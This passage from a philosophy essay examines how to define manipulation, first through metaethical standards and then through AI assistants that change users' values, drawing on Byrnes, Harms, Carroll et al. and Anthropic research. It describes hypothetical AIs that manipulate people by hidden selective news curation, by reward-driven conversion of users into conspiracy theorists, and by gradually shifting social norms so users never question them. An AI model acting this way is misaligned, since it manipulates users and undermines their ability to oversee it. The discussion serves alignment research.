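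Some readers will suspect that Blackburn has stopped being an anti-realist, since he says that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. The question whether there are moral facts does become less clear if everyone may use the word "fact". But this helps the expressivist against MacIntyre. If the deflationary sense of "fact" is enough, there are moral facts and good moral reasons. Otherwise, MacIntyre still needs to argue that good reasons require more than that sense provides.

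### Realism about morality, about reasons and about evidence

The dispute so far has been about morality, but definitions of manipulation mostly depend on other kinds of standards. Someone can be a realist only about evidence. She might hold that fossils are evidence for evolution however people feel about it, but that nothing is worth doing unless somebody cares about it. Another person might also be a realist about reasons for action, and think that everyone has reason to avoid agony even if they are indifferent to it. He need not be a realist about morality, since he may deny that we have any duty to spare other people agony.

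The versions of the bypass criterion differ in which of these views they need.

| Version | Standard it relies on | Realism it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Literal bypass | None, only facts about psychology | None |
| The influencer's own standards | Whatever the influencer accepts | None |
| The target's present beliefs and values | Whether her choices serve her ends | None, unless she must care about coherence whatever her attitudes |
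| Idealised endorsement | What counts as informed and error-free | At most realism about evidence, unless we need to know what her reasons are to decide which facts are relevant |
| Objective reasons | What people really have reason to do | Realism about reasons on the usual reading, and about morality if moral reasons count |
| Sufficient reflection, read as what the influencer owes | What people owe one another | Realism about morality, unless an anti-realist account of obligation will do |

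This suggests that someone who doubts that there are moral facts could use idealised endorsement, rely on ordinary facts about evidence, and leave morality out. Terence Cuneo's *The Normative Web* (2007) is a problem for this position. People find moral facts strange because they would bind us whatever we want, and because it is hard to see how science could detect them. Cuneo argues that facts about what we ought to believe have the same features. Someone who has studied the fossils ought to believe in evolution even if she doesn't want to. So if these features rule out moral facts, they also rule out facts about what we have reason to believe. But someone who denies that there are any reasons for belief cannot claim that we have reason to believe her. Cuneo concludes that we should accept both kinds of facts.

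Chris Heathwood has replied that facts about evidence may come down to facts about probability. To say that the fossils support evolution is to say that they make it likely, not that anyone ought to do or believe anything. The claim that cruelty is wrong seems to have no similar translation. If that is correct, there could be facts about evidence even if there are no moral facts.

Cuneo could answer that we still need a norm of believing what is likely. Perhaps we do, but we can often test for subversion without it. When Sunstein's officials announce a tripled risk, we can compare the risk people come to believe in with the actual one. Nearly all of them would want their belief to be accurate, so we can say that the officials misled them, judging by a standard they already accept. Whether it would be irrational to reject that standard matters only for the rare person who does not care whether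 her beliefs are accurate.

### A standard from within each person's outlook

Constructivists accept that there are truths about what we have reason to do, but hold that these truths depend on our practical point of view (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructivism in Metaethics*). Sharon Street's version seems well suited to a theory of manipulation because it takes the standard from each person's outlook. Greif (2025) explains in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* that, on Street's view, you have a reason to do something if the judgement that you have it "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of your other judgements about reasons. A judgement withstands scrutiny if it follows from those other judgements, the ordinary facts, and certain rules people must follow to count as making judgements about reasons at all.

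One of these rules connects ends with means. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* adapts an example of Street's in which someone judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, but does not realise she has to take a plane. By her own standards, she has a reason to take one. If a travel agent who earns commission on rail tickets tells her that the train is just as fast, he leads her away from what she has reason to do. We can say this without knowing whether the trip is worth making.

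On Street's view, the verdict also doesn't depend on who gives it. On Noggle's early account, the influencer's beliefs about how people should think determine whether he acted manipulatively. For Street, the traveller's own outlook determines her reasons, so two observers who disagree about whether she had reason to fly are disagreeing about the same thing.

The usual objection to Street is Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer. On her view, he has most reason to torture people. This implication is hard to accept in a theory of reasons, but it is less of a problem for a definition of manipulation. If a servant saves a prisoner by telling Caligula that the man is already dead, he subverts Caligula's reason. We would naturally call this manipulation, and the servant has an excellent reason for it from his own standpoint.

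Conflicts between a person's values cause more trouble. Greif describes Joe, who values both long-term health and smoking. It follows from his concern for health that he should not smoke, and from his enjoyment of smoking that he should give up on health. Street says we should start from the judgements he holds most strongly, because they are more truly his. Greif replies that this rule is not part of what it is to value something. Joe may be thinking badly if he starts from his weaker wish to smoke, but he is still valuing something.

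This matters because an advertiser's skill often lies in getting people to start reasoning from the wrong desire. A picture that makes Joe think of the pleasure of smoking before he thinks of his lungs need not give him any false beliefs. To say that it made him reason badly, we need the rule that he should consider his stronger values first. Street could say that Joe accepts this rule himself. Greif doubts that people have views about the order in which to consider their values, but people do say things like "I lost sight of what really matters to me", which is close to expressing such a view.

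The outlook may also contain too little to settle the matter. In the paper on indeterminacy, a customer judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also the reverse. According to Street, judgements that conflict this directly are not genuine, so they give her no reason to choose either dish. If so, a waiter who exploits her confusion to sell her the more expensive dish does not lead her away from any reason to prefer the other. This is awkward because people are easiest to manipulate when they are confused.

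Greif adds that Street agrees with Cuneo in treating reasons for belief and reasons for action alike, but makes both depend on a person's standpoint. If a conspiracy theorist takes every official denial as confirmation, then someone who shows him another denial may be giving him excellent evidence by his own standards. We can still say that he ends up with a false belief, but it is harder for Street to say that he reasoned badly.

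### When the influence changes the outlook

The hardest case for constructivism is influence that replaces the values that supply the standard. Beth's old values count against what the dean's psychologists did to her, but her new ones count in favour of it. Street's definition of a reason does not determine which set of values we should use to judge the change.

Greif shows how serious this problem is with an example inspired by Jaeger. Alex used to belong to the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it. If he has learned no relevant new facts, and nothing in his old outlook counted decisively against his racism, then on Street's view he had no conclusive reason at the time not to join, and he is mistaken if he now thinks he did. Greif calls this "evaluative shortsightedness" and argues that it also applies to the future. If your values will change radically, and no factual mistake is involved,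 you cannot correctly judge now whether your future self will have good priorities.

A constructivist can avoid some of these problems by judging the process rather than the result, from the outlook the person had when the process began. Mitchell-Yellin (2015), in *Aligning with the Good*, compares Street's picture to Neurath's boat, whose sailors have to repair it at sea and can replace any plank while standing on the others. Similarly, you can question any of your values by relying on the rest, and can deliberately change them in this way. The psychologists changed Beth's values while she was asleep, so she did not revise them this way herself, and she would have objected if she had known.

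This test gives the right verdict on Beth, and it doesn't necessarily count against whoever helped Alex. Suppose a colleague kept inviting Alex to dinner with a Black family, hoping he would change his mind. The old Alex would have hated the result, but he may have accepted that getting to know people is a reasonable way to form an opinion of them. If so, the colleague used a method Alex already approved of. But if Alex had been a more thorough racist, he might have rejected the method too, because he thought friendship across racial lines was corrupting. The test would then count against the colleague, and we could find nothing in Alex's old outlook to justify a different verdict.

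The boat analogy also has a problem with gradual changes. Greif imagines someone with five values who wrongly concludes that one of them conflicts with the others and drops it. She then makes a similar mistake about a second value and takes on a new one. On Street's view, her reasons change after each mistake, so her errors can help determine what she ought to do. A patient recruiter could exploit this by first persuading a student, with a bad argument, that her love of music is incompatible with her concern for the poor. We can still identify the bad argument by the standards she had at the time and say that the recruiter subverted her reason. But once her outlook has changed, she may have no reason to go back to music, even if she learns what he did.

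*Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* suggests asking what policies we should adopt towards our future reasons, which could help here. Someone might be happy for her tastes to change as she gets older but not want a person who profits from the change to bring it about. Such a policy would be part of her present outlook, so a constructivist could use it to judge later influences. This approach would not help people who have no such policy, or whose policy was itself produced by manipulation.

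Greif also questions whether Street's theory lets us tell when someone's values have changed. A smoker who values his health says "To hell with it!" and lights another cigarette. Perhaps he has misjudged how much health matters to him, or perhaps it now matters less. Likewise, the father who gives in to his child's nagging may have changed his mind rather than acted against his better judgement. Greif thinks that if we cannot use the theory to tell these cases apart, it gives us no grounds for saying that the smoker made a mistake. That seems too quick. If the smoker is ashamed the next morning and throws the packet away, we have some evidence that his values stayed the same. Even if that evidence is weak, it does not follow that there is no difference between misjudging his values and changing them.

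### Why trust informed reflection?

Street and Wood both go beyond what people actually think. Street counts facts that the traveller doesn't know, and Wood asks how people would want to choose if they were thinking lucidly. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) challenges anyone who does this while denying that there are truths independent of our attitudes.

Enoch compares informed reflection to checking a watch's battery. It makes sense to check the battery before relying on the watch, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch made it three o'clock by pointing to three, there would be no reason to check, since any reading would be correct. Likewise, a realist can say that informed reflection is better because we are more likely to discover what is really valuable that way. But if attitudes make things valuable, Enoch asks, why should the attitudes we would have after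 reflection count for more than the ones we have now?

Suppose Irving flatters Tonya into lending him money, and she is delighted with both the flattery and the loan. She would object if she knew that he laughed about it with his friends. A test based on her actual attitudes implies that nothing is wrong. We get a better verdict if we use the attitudes she would have if she were informed, but Enoch would suspect us of choosing that test to get that verdict. He argues that a theory needs some rationale besides giving the right results.

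A defender of idealisation might point out that people already trust their desires more when they are well informed. Enoch replies that this practice reflects an implicit belief in independent values, so an anti-realist cannot use it to support her theory. But he concedes that she has a stronger position if she openly proposes to revise our ordinary ideas about value. This concession is important because many leading defenders of idealised accounts proposed such a revision, as Sobel observes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009).

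Sobel also offers a rationale that he thinks Enoch overlooked. He discusses a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. In one sense she wants the marriage, but she wants it as she falsely imagines it. If she understood what it would be like, any desire she still had would be for the marriage as it really is. The point of giving her information is to ensure that her attitude is toward the option itself. This rationale does not presuppose any independent fact about whether she ought to want it.

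Sobel's model is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her clean her palate between flavours and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They can design the test without any idea which flavour should win. The fact they are trying to get right is what each flavour is like for her to eat. Sobel also denies that only our actual desires can connect us with what is good for us. If you would love butter pecan ice cream, it suits you even if you have never thought of trying it. Enoch rejected the defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

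Sobel is writing about what benefits a person, but his rationale extends well to deception. The woman who bought the house in a hurry wanted it because she thought she was about to lose it to another couple, but she wasn't. Tonya was pleased to help Irving because she thought he was an admirer, which he wasn't. In both cases we can prefer the informed attitude without assuming any moral facts, because the uninformed one was a response to a situation that did not exist.

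The rationale is less helpful when the dispute is about emotion. Fear might distort our judgement of an option as toothpaste distorts taste, in which case we should disregard what people want when they are frightened. Or fear might be part of appreciating what a danger is like. Sobel wants the idealised person to know accurately what an option would feel like, as well as the facts about it, so he cannot simply exclude emotion. He also acknowledges that perfect acquaintance with every option may be impossible. For example, someone who has experienced many first kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never been kissed would.

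The ice cream test helps even less when someone has changed a person's tastes. Suppose that years of advertising have made a shopper care a lot about status, and that she would enjoy a new car exactly as much as she expects to. She wants the car as it really is. Without the advertisements she might have found the same car boring, and that response would have been just as accurate. We can use the test to find out which flavour a person likes best, but not to decide which of two palates she should have.

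A theory of manipulation can give Enoch another answer, even if a theory of value cannot. Most people already object to being misled, so when we ask what Tonya would think if she knew the truth about Irving, we may be applying a standard she holds now. Sobel mentions two proposals of this kind. Bernard Williams thought that any rational deliberator has a general interest in being correctly informed, a view Sobel has criticised elsewhere. Connie Rosati looks to what we would want under conditions that we ourselves find authoritative.

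Rosati's proposal fits manipulation well because it lets people differ in the conditions they accept for making decisions. A patient may sincerely ask her doctor not to tell her how long she is likely to live. If full information were always the test, we would judge her later choices by what she would want if she knew, even though she has decided not to know. Rosati's approach lets us respect that decision if she made it under conditions that she accepts. The drawback is that someone who truly did not mind being deceived would have no complaint about lies. I suspect that very few people feel this way about deception, although many don't mind being flattered.

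### Which standard the criterion needs

Identifying manipulation does not require moral realism. An atheist can tell which remarks are blasphemous by a religion's standards without believing that any of them is a sin. Similarly, someone who thinks all moral claims are false can see that the estate agent made the buyer choose in a way she would reject. He could not add that the agent wronged her, because that is a moral claim, but the definition does not depend on it.

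The criterion needs some standard of reasoning once it goes beyond literal bypass, but a procedural one is enough for most everyday cases. A realist, an expressivist and a constructivist can all apply that standard and would agree about the estate agent, even though they disagree about what gives the standard its authority.

They differ over Jacques if his view of a godless life was coherent and no fact would have changed it. Street then has to say that he had no reason to live, and so that his cousin did not lead him away from one. A realist about reasons can say that he had such a reason and failed to see it, and so can an expressivist who accepts a norm in favour of staying alive in his situation. The criterion needs a substantive standard here, such as the reasons Renzo appeals to, and realism is only one account of what it means to hold such a standard. Realism also does not settle which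 standard to hold, since two realists could agree that there is a fact about whether Jacques had reason to live and still disagree about what that fact is.

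## Can the test separate good from bad changes in values made by AI?

You can check a new belief against the facts, but a change in what you care about also changes the standard you use to judge it. Someone who has come to care more about tenants will usually be glad she has, even if the idea would have dismayed her a year earlier.

### Answers, footage and selection

Suppose Ruth eats meat most days and uses an AI assistant for recipes, shopping and news. She knows that farm animals suffer to some extent but has never thought it mattered much. Six months later, she has given up meat and thinks their suffering matters a great deal.

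The assistant could have brought this about in several ways. It might have answered her questions about farming accurately, even when the answers favoured eating meat. It might have shown her vivid footage from a pig farm, all of it real and typical of the farms that supply her supermarket. Or it might have spent the six months choosing what to emphasise, putting bean stews at the top of the recipes and slaughterhouses at the top of the news, and leaving out the advice about iron and the farmers' side of the story, without ever telling her anything false.

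The answers pass Sunstein's test because they gave Ruth plenty to reflect on. The footage may pass too, like his graphic cigarette packets, if Ruth had read that pigs live in crowded sheds without grasping what that was like. But vivid footage can also mislead. A film of a hip operation would horrify most people, but their horror would have no bearing on whether they should have the operation. The selection is the hardest of the three for Sunstein to condemn, even though it looks like the clearest case of manipulation, because Ruth may have thought carefully about every article she read. The selection fails his test only if "sufficiently" refers to what she was owed, such as a balanced choice of news or a warning that she was not getting one.

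Wood asks whether Ruth would endorse choosing in this way if she were thinking clearly. She would surely endorse getting accurate answers to her own questions. She might endorse watching the footage if she thinks people should be willing to look at what they pay for, or reject it if she thinks squeamishness is no guide to ethics. She would very likely reject six months of undisclosed selection. Wood's test therefore does better than Sunstein's here, since it counts against the selection without a theory of what an assistant owes its users.

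However, we have to decide which Ruth to ask. At the start, she would have said that the selection hid things she considered important. By the end, she may think those omissions trivial beside the pigs' suffering, and be glad that the assistant was hard on her. Many people in her position would still object to the method while welcoming the result, and for them Wood's test works. But if Ruth now approves of the method too, her earlier and later selves disagree, even if both have their facts right. To say that only one of them is thinking lucidly, we would have to decide how much pigs matter.

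### Running the example backwards

We can test whether these verdicts depend on the outcome by reversing it. Suppose Ruth instead starts as a committed vegetarian, and the assistant leads her to eat meat by answering her questions accurately, by showing her a film of pigs on a sunny hillside, or by spending six months putting roasts and stories about anaemia in front of her.

Selecting the answers this way is as objectionable as before, even though the answers themselves are just as innocent. Anyone who condemns the selection only when it leads to eating pork is objecting to the diet rather than the influence.

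The footage is more complicated. If nearly all the pork in Ruth's supermarket comes from indoor farms, the film of the hillside misrepresents it and the film of the shed does not. People who eat meat can accept that factual difference. But suppose the assistant instead shows her a film of a family enjoying a Christmas dinner, which is as real and typical as the shed. Someone who counts the film of the dinner as manipulation, but not the film of the shed, has to say that pity is a better guide to what we should eat than the pleasure of a shared meal. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what matters, not about how Ruth reasoned.

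A procedural standard thus separates good from bad *methods* of changing someone's values fairly well, and it gives the same verdict on a method whichever way the values change. But it doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. The standard may still be enough for Ruth if she only wants to know whether the assistant treated her fairly. The people who train an assistant that will talk to her for years need more, because they have to decide which changes it should be willing to cause. They can't rule out every change, since even accurate answers can change what someone cares about.

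### Byrnes's search for a definition

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (11 May 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reviewed the attempts to draw this line. He wants a definition exact enough to build into an AI's motivation, so that a system much cleverer than we are could not get around it. He concludes that nobody has found such a definition and that none may exist.

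Byrnes thinks our ordinary concept of manipulation is confused. In his view, we say someone manipulated Ruth when the causes of her action lead back to that person's free will and not to hers, and we picture free will as having no causes of its own. But all desires have causes, and the better a system can predict Ruth, the more of those causes it will find. He adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

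This diagnosis doesn't fit every case. One reply to Byrnes describes deception, without mentioning free will, as one party communicating falsehoods or half-truths and the other acting on the resulting false beliefs in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Wood's estate agent fits that description. But when an assistant changes someone's values by choosing which true stories to tell, there may be no false belief, and we need another way to say what went wrong.

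### What Ruth would value if the AI had done nothing

Max Harms suggested a stopgap in a 2024 post that Byrnes discusses. It penalises the AI for any difference between what a person values and what she would have valued if the AI had done nothing. Harms admitted that this would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the drawback was more serious still, because plain facts can change what people want.

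Harms replied in the comments that the penalty should apply only to a person's ultimate values, not to the plans they base on them. Under this rule, an AI may tell someone that the shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but said he had no good idea how to give such an abstract goal to the brain-like AI he works on.

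Harms's distinction sorts Ruth's questions and answers more finely than Sunstein's test or Wood's. The answers changed only her plans if she had always hated the thought of hurting animals and did not know that farms did so. If they made her care about pigs for the first time, they changed her values, and the AI should have avoided giving them. But a single sentence can change both plans and values, and Ruth herself may not be able to tell which it changed.

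The proposal also rules out the footage and the selection in both directions, so it is neutral only because it treats every change in values as bad. If a teenager lost his contempt for foreigners by talking to an AI, that would count as a failure of the system.

The baseline is not neutral either. Without the assistant, Ruth would still have been influenced by supermarket advertisements, her family and other companies' chatbots. An AI that keeps her values where those influences would have taken them in effect helps whoever would have influenced her most. Harms makes an exception for a moving story that offsets some other pressure, but only if the story brings her closer to the baseline. This exception doesn't protect her from the advertisers, because their influence is part of the baseline.

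### What Ruth would value after reflection

A different baseline is what Ruth would conclude if she could reflect for an unlimited time in good conditions. On this proposal, the AI counsels her when it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulates her when it moves her away. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, but he wonders whether such reflection has a well-defined result, whether someone with infinite time would go mad, and whether we would be happy with the result if there were one. He also doesn't know how to train an AI to pursue it.

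Under this proposal, only the outcome matters in Ruth's case, not how the assistant changed her mind. Suppose that ideal reflection would make her a vegetarian. The answers, the footage and the selection then all count as counsel, and so might a lie about pigs. If the assistant leads her towards meat instead, they all count as manipulation, including the accurate answers. Requiring the AI to use only methods she would endorse on reflection would bring back the circularity of idealised endorsement.

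Christian Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) uses a more modest ideal. On this account, an AI's statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly, with the relevant information and enough time to consider it. Researchers could approximate this test by showing Ruth the articles that the assistant passed over, giving her two weeks, and seeing whether she still refuses meat. The test also requires no evidence about what the AI intended.

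The test works better for choices than for values. If Ruth reads the missing articles and still refuses meat, she may be right about pigs, or six months of selection may have left her unable to take a farmer's arguments seriously. We could instead ask what the earlier Ruth would have chosen, but we would have to give her the relevant information, and it is unclear whether that includes the film of the shed. She may come to think like the later Ruth if we show it to her, but a vegetarian will say she is badly informed if we don't. Another problem is that the definition applies to individual statements, and no single statement in the six months changed her views much. This is easier to fix, since we can test the whole series.

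In another reply to Byrnes, a commenter sketches a more elaborate scheme, based on a tentative understanding of work by the Alignment Research Center. The AI acts only if Ruth's possible future selves approve on the whole, including the selves she would have become if it had acted differently. The commenter imagines an AI that can give someone a series of experiences that change how much she cares about cats compared with dogs. The first moves her by 1/2, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/8 and so on. If each is equally likely to push either way, her future selves are spread evenly from one unit below her present position to one unit above it, and most reasonable ways of combining their views leave her where she is.

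But suppose one experience moves her a full unit towards cats, and nothing moves her towards dogs. If we give equal weight to the histories with and without it, the combined view moves half a unit towards cats. The film of the shed may be such an experience. How far the scheme allows it to change Ruth depends on the weight we give to the histories in which she sees it, and the commenter acknowledges that these weights are hard to choose.

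### An AI with no stake in what Ruth wants

One possible requirement, which Byrnes rejects, is that the AI be indifferent to what Ruth ends up wanting. What it tells her may change what she wants, but it must not choose what to tell her for that purpose. Byrnes says that this matches our intuitions well. But he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths and explain them to us, and he doubts that anyone can explain something difficult without caring whether the listener understands. A good explainer notices where people are confused and plans how to correct them. Since people's desires depend on their beliefs, an AI that plans what Ruth will understand is also partly planning what she will want.

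One commenter suggests that an AI could try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments without caring what they conclude. This seems like an improvement, and it is close to what we expect of a good ethics teacher. It fits the accurate answers well, but to apply it to the footage, the AI would have to know whether seeing a slaughterhouse is part of understanding slaughter.

Another commenter proposes a way to detect an AI that isn't indifferent. If it is determined to make people want pink ponies, it will adapt its arguments until each listener wants them, so we can predict the outcome without knowing who the listener is. When an AI gives honest counsel, the outcome depends on the person. A company could look for this pattern by checking whether users with very different values all gave up meat. However, a good mathematics teacher also brings every pupil to the same answer.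 If there is a fact about how much pigs matter, accurate information might lead everyone to it. Convergence alone is suspicious only if there is no such fact, or if people can reasonably differ about it.

A more practical suggestion in the same discussion is to tell the AI to avoid influencing you in ways you would call manipulation and to report borderline cases. An honest assistant would then have to tell Ruth that it had been putting slaughterhouses at the top of her news, and she could tell it to stop. Someone objected that an AI with strong enough preferences could steer people into never asking. Even if the AI doesn't do that, the report helps Ruth only if it comes early, while she still minds.

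### Trusting the person you will become

Two of the researchers whose work Byrnes criticises also replied to him. One of them, Jacob Cannell, had proposed that AI should increase people's empowerment, roughly their ability to achieve whatever goals they have. He conceded that an AI with this aim might find that manipulating people was the best way to increase their long-term potential. But he thinks every approach to making AI safe faces this trade-off, just as parents face it with their children.

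Abram Demski gives a more helpful answer, distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate ways of changing your mind by whether you would now trust the opinion you would have afterwards. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more. They don't think that wanting it would show it was worth having. Byrnes thought "legitimate" was probably a better word than "not manipulative" for what we want from AI, but not the exact definition he wanted. Demski agrees that he has not explained what makes a change legitimate.

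Demski's idea does settle whether to ask Ruth before or after her opinion changes. He would ask her beforehand, like a constructivist who judges a process from the outlook the person had when it began, and Byrnes agrees with that timing. Ruth could say at the start that she would trust an opinion formed from accurate answers but not one formed from six months of hidden selection, whichever way her opinion might change. This has the same drawback as the constructivist's approach, since the test relies on her own view of evidence, including any prejudices.

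### A model in which the AI can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. In the standard model of an AI's decisions, a Markov decision process, the AI takes an action *a* in state *s*, moves to a new state *s′* and receives a reward. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A fixed reward function represents what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), so her evaluation of the same action can vary with her cognitive state, and the AI's actions can change that state.

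In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so his first exposure has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later exposure at 100. If the AI adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step, the total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and 100 after three. Over any period longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert him. Engineers create this incentive when they train a recommender system to maximise clicks over time, even if nobody gives it the goal of converting users, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

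The original Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them. No policy is best by both standards. Most of us side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Ruth's story could fit those numbers if the exposures are films of the shed and the initial −100 is her distress at the first one. Many people will think the AI helped her. So we may not be able to identify the correct verdict from the mathematical structure alone.

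Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could have when preferences change. They find that each either rewards influence people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. In Ruth's case, the objectives and their main problems would be as follows.

| Preferences the AI tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Ruth's at each moment | It gains by making her easier to satisfy |
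| Ruth's at the end | It may change her in any way that she will approve of later |
| Ruth's at the start | It may stop her from changing her mind, or lead her into a life she will dislike |
| Those she would have had without the AI | It cannot help her to improve on them |
| Ruth's at each moment, without affecting how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Ruth's now, ignoring the future | Some influence, such as clickbait, still pays immediately |
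| A single set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| Every set she could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

The danger of relying on initial preferences is less obvious than the others. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves Derek's initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however miserable he is.

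The last objective in the table is their own proposal. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ that the person could reach, where EU is expected total reward and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. From these policies, the AI must choose one that can't be improved by one possible self's standards without becoming worse by another's. Time-saving recipes that suit any diet would probably pass. The film of the shed would fail if the Ruth who enjoys bacon would rather never see it. Even accurate answers might fail if they were likely to change what she cares about.

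*Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this model, notes that doing nothing always satisfies the condition and predicts that the criterion would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues had already acknowledged that their proposal was conservative. They suggest that if nothing a system can do is unambiguously good, its designers should consider whether to build it at all.

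The model's reward functions also can't directly evaluate a change from one θ to another, which Wood's definition requires. They evaluate what the AI does. Ruth can express a preference for or against pork, but she can express only indirectly that she doesn't want hidden selection to change her mind. Carroll and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest allowing preferences about such changes. The model could then represent Ruth's answer to Demski's question, although the AI could influence those preferences too.

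### Value judgements in real conversations

Ruth is invented, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic have looked for distorted value judgements in real conversations. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), they used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude models during a week in December 2025. They count a value judgement as distorted if it is "inauthentic" to the person's own values, meaning deep guiding principles and not passing preferences.

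A conversation seldom reveals someone's deepest values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for distortion, which arises when users delegate moral judgements to the AI. In moderate cases, users regularly treat the AI as the authority on right and wrong, for instance by asking it whether they are a good person. In severe cases, they do this systematically and may say that they trust only the AI for ethical guidance.

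Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations, and were less common than severe potential for distorted beliefs about reality, at 0.076%. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues call a conservative figure, this implies between 10,000 and 76,000 severe cases a day involving value judgements. The AI typically judged people in the user's life, for example by calling a partner toxic or narcissistic and telling the user to leave. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

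The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgement had actually become distorted, but they found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. They warn that the lack of distorted value judgements is not very reassuring, because they could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had really changed would be unlikely to do that.

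In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to people's long-term interests, though the ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer. Either way, a company that trains its models on such ratings may reward them for taking over moral judgements. A preference model, used to score possible replies during training, sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to score helpful, honest and harmless replies higher.

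These methods would probably miss the selective assistant. Someone who only asks for recipes and news has not delegated any moral judgement, and privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could not have seen a pattern that took six months to develop. Their definition also has difficulty with Ruth. By the end she has new values, and her refusal to eat meat is authentic to them. We could call her judgement distorted only by measuring it against her old values.

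### Influence that nobody intended

The selective assistant need not have had any view about meat. Suppose the company designed it only to show Ruth stories she was likely to open. She lingered over one about pigs, so it showed her another, and after six months she had given up meat, although nobody had wanted this to happen.

Sunstein's definition requires an attempt to influence a choice. The company tried to influence which stories Ruth opened, but not what she ate, so the definition covers at most her clicks. The indifference proposal has the same gap, because the assistant had no stake in what Ruth came to value. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for trickery accounts, because they depend on the manipulator's intentions and most people think AI systems have none. The paper suggests that unintended manipulation by AI may be a much greater risk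 than people deliberately using AI to manipulate.

Klenk's idea that manipulators are careless about revealing reasons fits this case better. The assistant chose stories because Ruth would open them, whether or not they helped her see reasons. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, also argues that manipulation need not be hidden, so the company could not clear itself just by publicly explaining how the feed works.

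In a later essay, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) starts from the person who is influenced. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's situation would be the same if Iago were a machine. If Othello had suspected his wife because of a bad dream, his suspicion would be tragic but not manipulated. And if she really had been unfaithful, he could still complain about how Iago had led him to believe it.

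Ruth could make the same complaint even if she is now right about pigs. But this definition of being manipulated is moralised, and whether an injustice explains her new diet depends on what she was entitled to expect from her news feed.

Carroll and colleagues propose looking for an incentive to influence people instead of an intention. An objective creates such an incentive if every policy that is optimal by that objective changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with doing nothing. Engineers can investigate whether the incentive exists without deciding whether a machine can intend anything. They can use it to identify which systems to watch, but not which influence to prevent, because some systems, such as therapy chatbots, are meant to change people.

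### One assistant and millions of users

One company's assistant may serve a large part of a country. Suppose the assistant's selection of news makes each user one percentage point more likely to give up meat within a year. Ruth could not notice an effect of that size, and a test of her conversations would probably find nothing wrong. But among 50 million users, half a million more people would give up meat. Benn and Lazar's point about whole structures applies here. Newspapers can have similar effects, but their readers often know which way a paper leans and can buy a different one.

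Influence on this scale can also change what people consider a fair selection. Ruth's sense of balanced coverage comes partly from the people around her. If they use the same assistant, their views will shift with hers, and a selection of stories that seemed slanted in January may seem ordinary by December.

Byrnes imagines an AI that has a goal of its own but also wants to follow social norms and avoid manipulating people. He worries that it might pursue the goal by gradually shifting the norms, while regarding each step as helpful advice. Training it to use people's judgements of what is manipulative might not help, because those judgements would be shifting too. He isn't sure how serious the danger is, since an AI that cared about norms might recognise the pattern and avoid it.

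Harms's baseline is also harder to apply to a whole population. If the assistant had done nothing for Ruth alone, she would still have lived among friends and shopkeepers whose values it had changed. We need to know what she would value if it had done nothing for anyone, but nobody can observe that society. The company could get some idea by offering different selections of news in randomly chosen towns and comparing them after a year. This would show how much the assistant had changed people's values, but not whether the change was for the better. Carroll and colleagues think their model could be extended to the changing preferences of a group. But people will probably approve of the values they ended up with, whether their town has given up meat or still eats it.

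## How do laws and AI developers word the ban, and what do they leave to judgement?

Lawmakers and AI companies have banned manipulation without an agreed definition of it, and they may not have needed one. Courts apply rules against negligence without a definition that decides every case in advance, and several philosophers think we can treat manipulation similarly. These philosophers disagree about whether a good definition is impossible or merely unnecessary.

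### Doing without a definition

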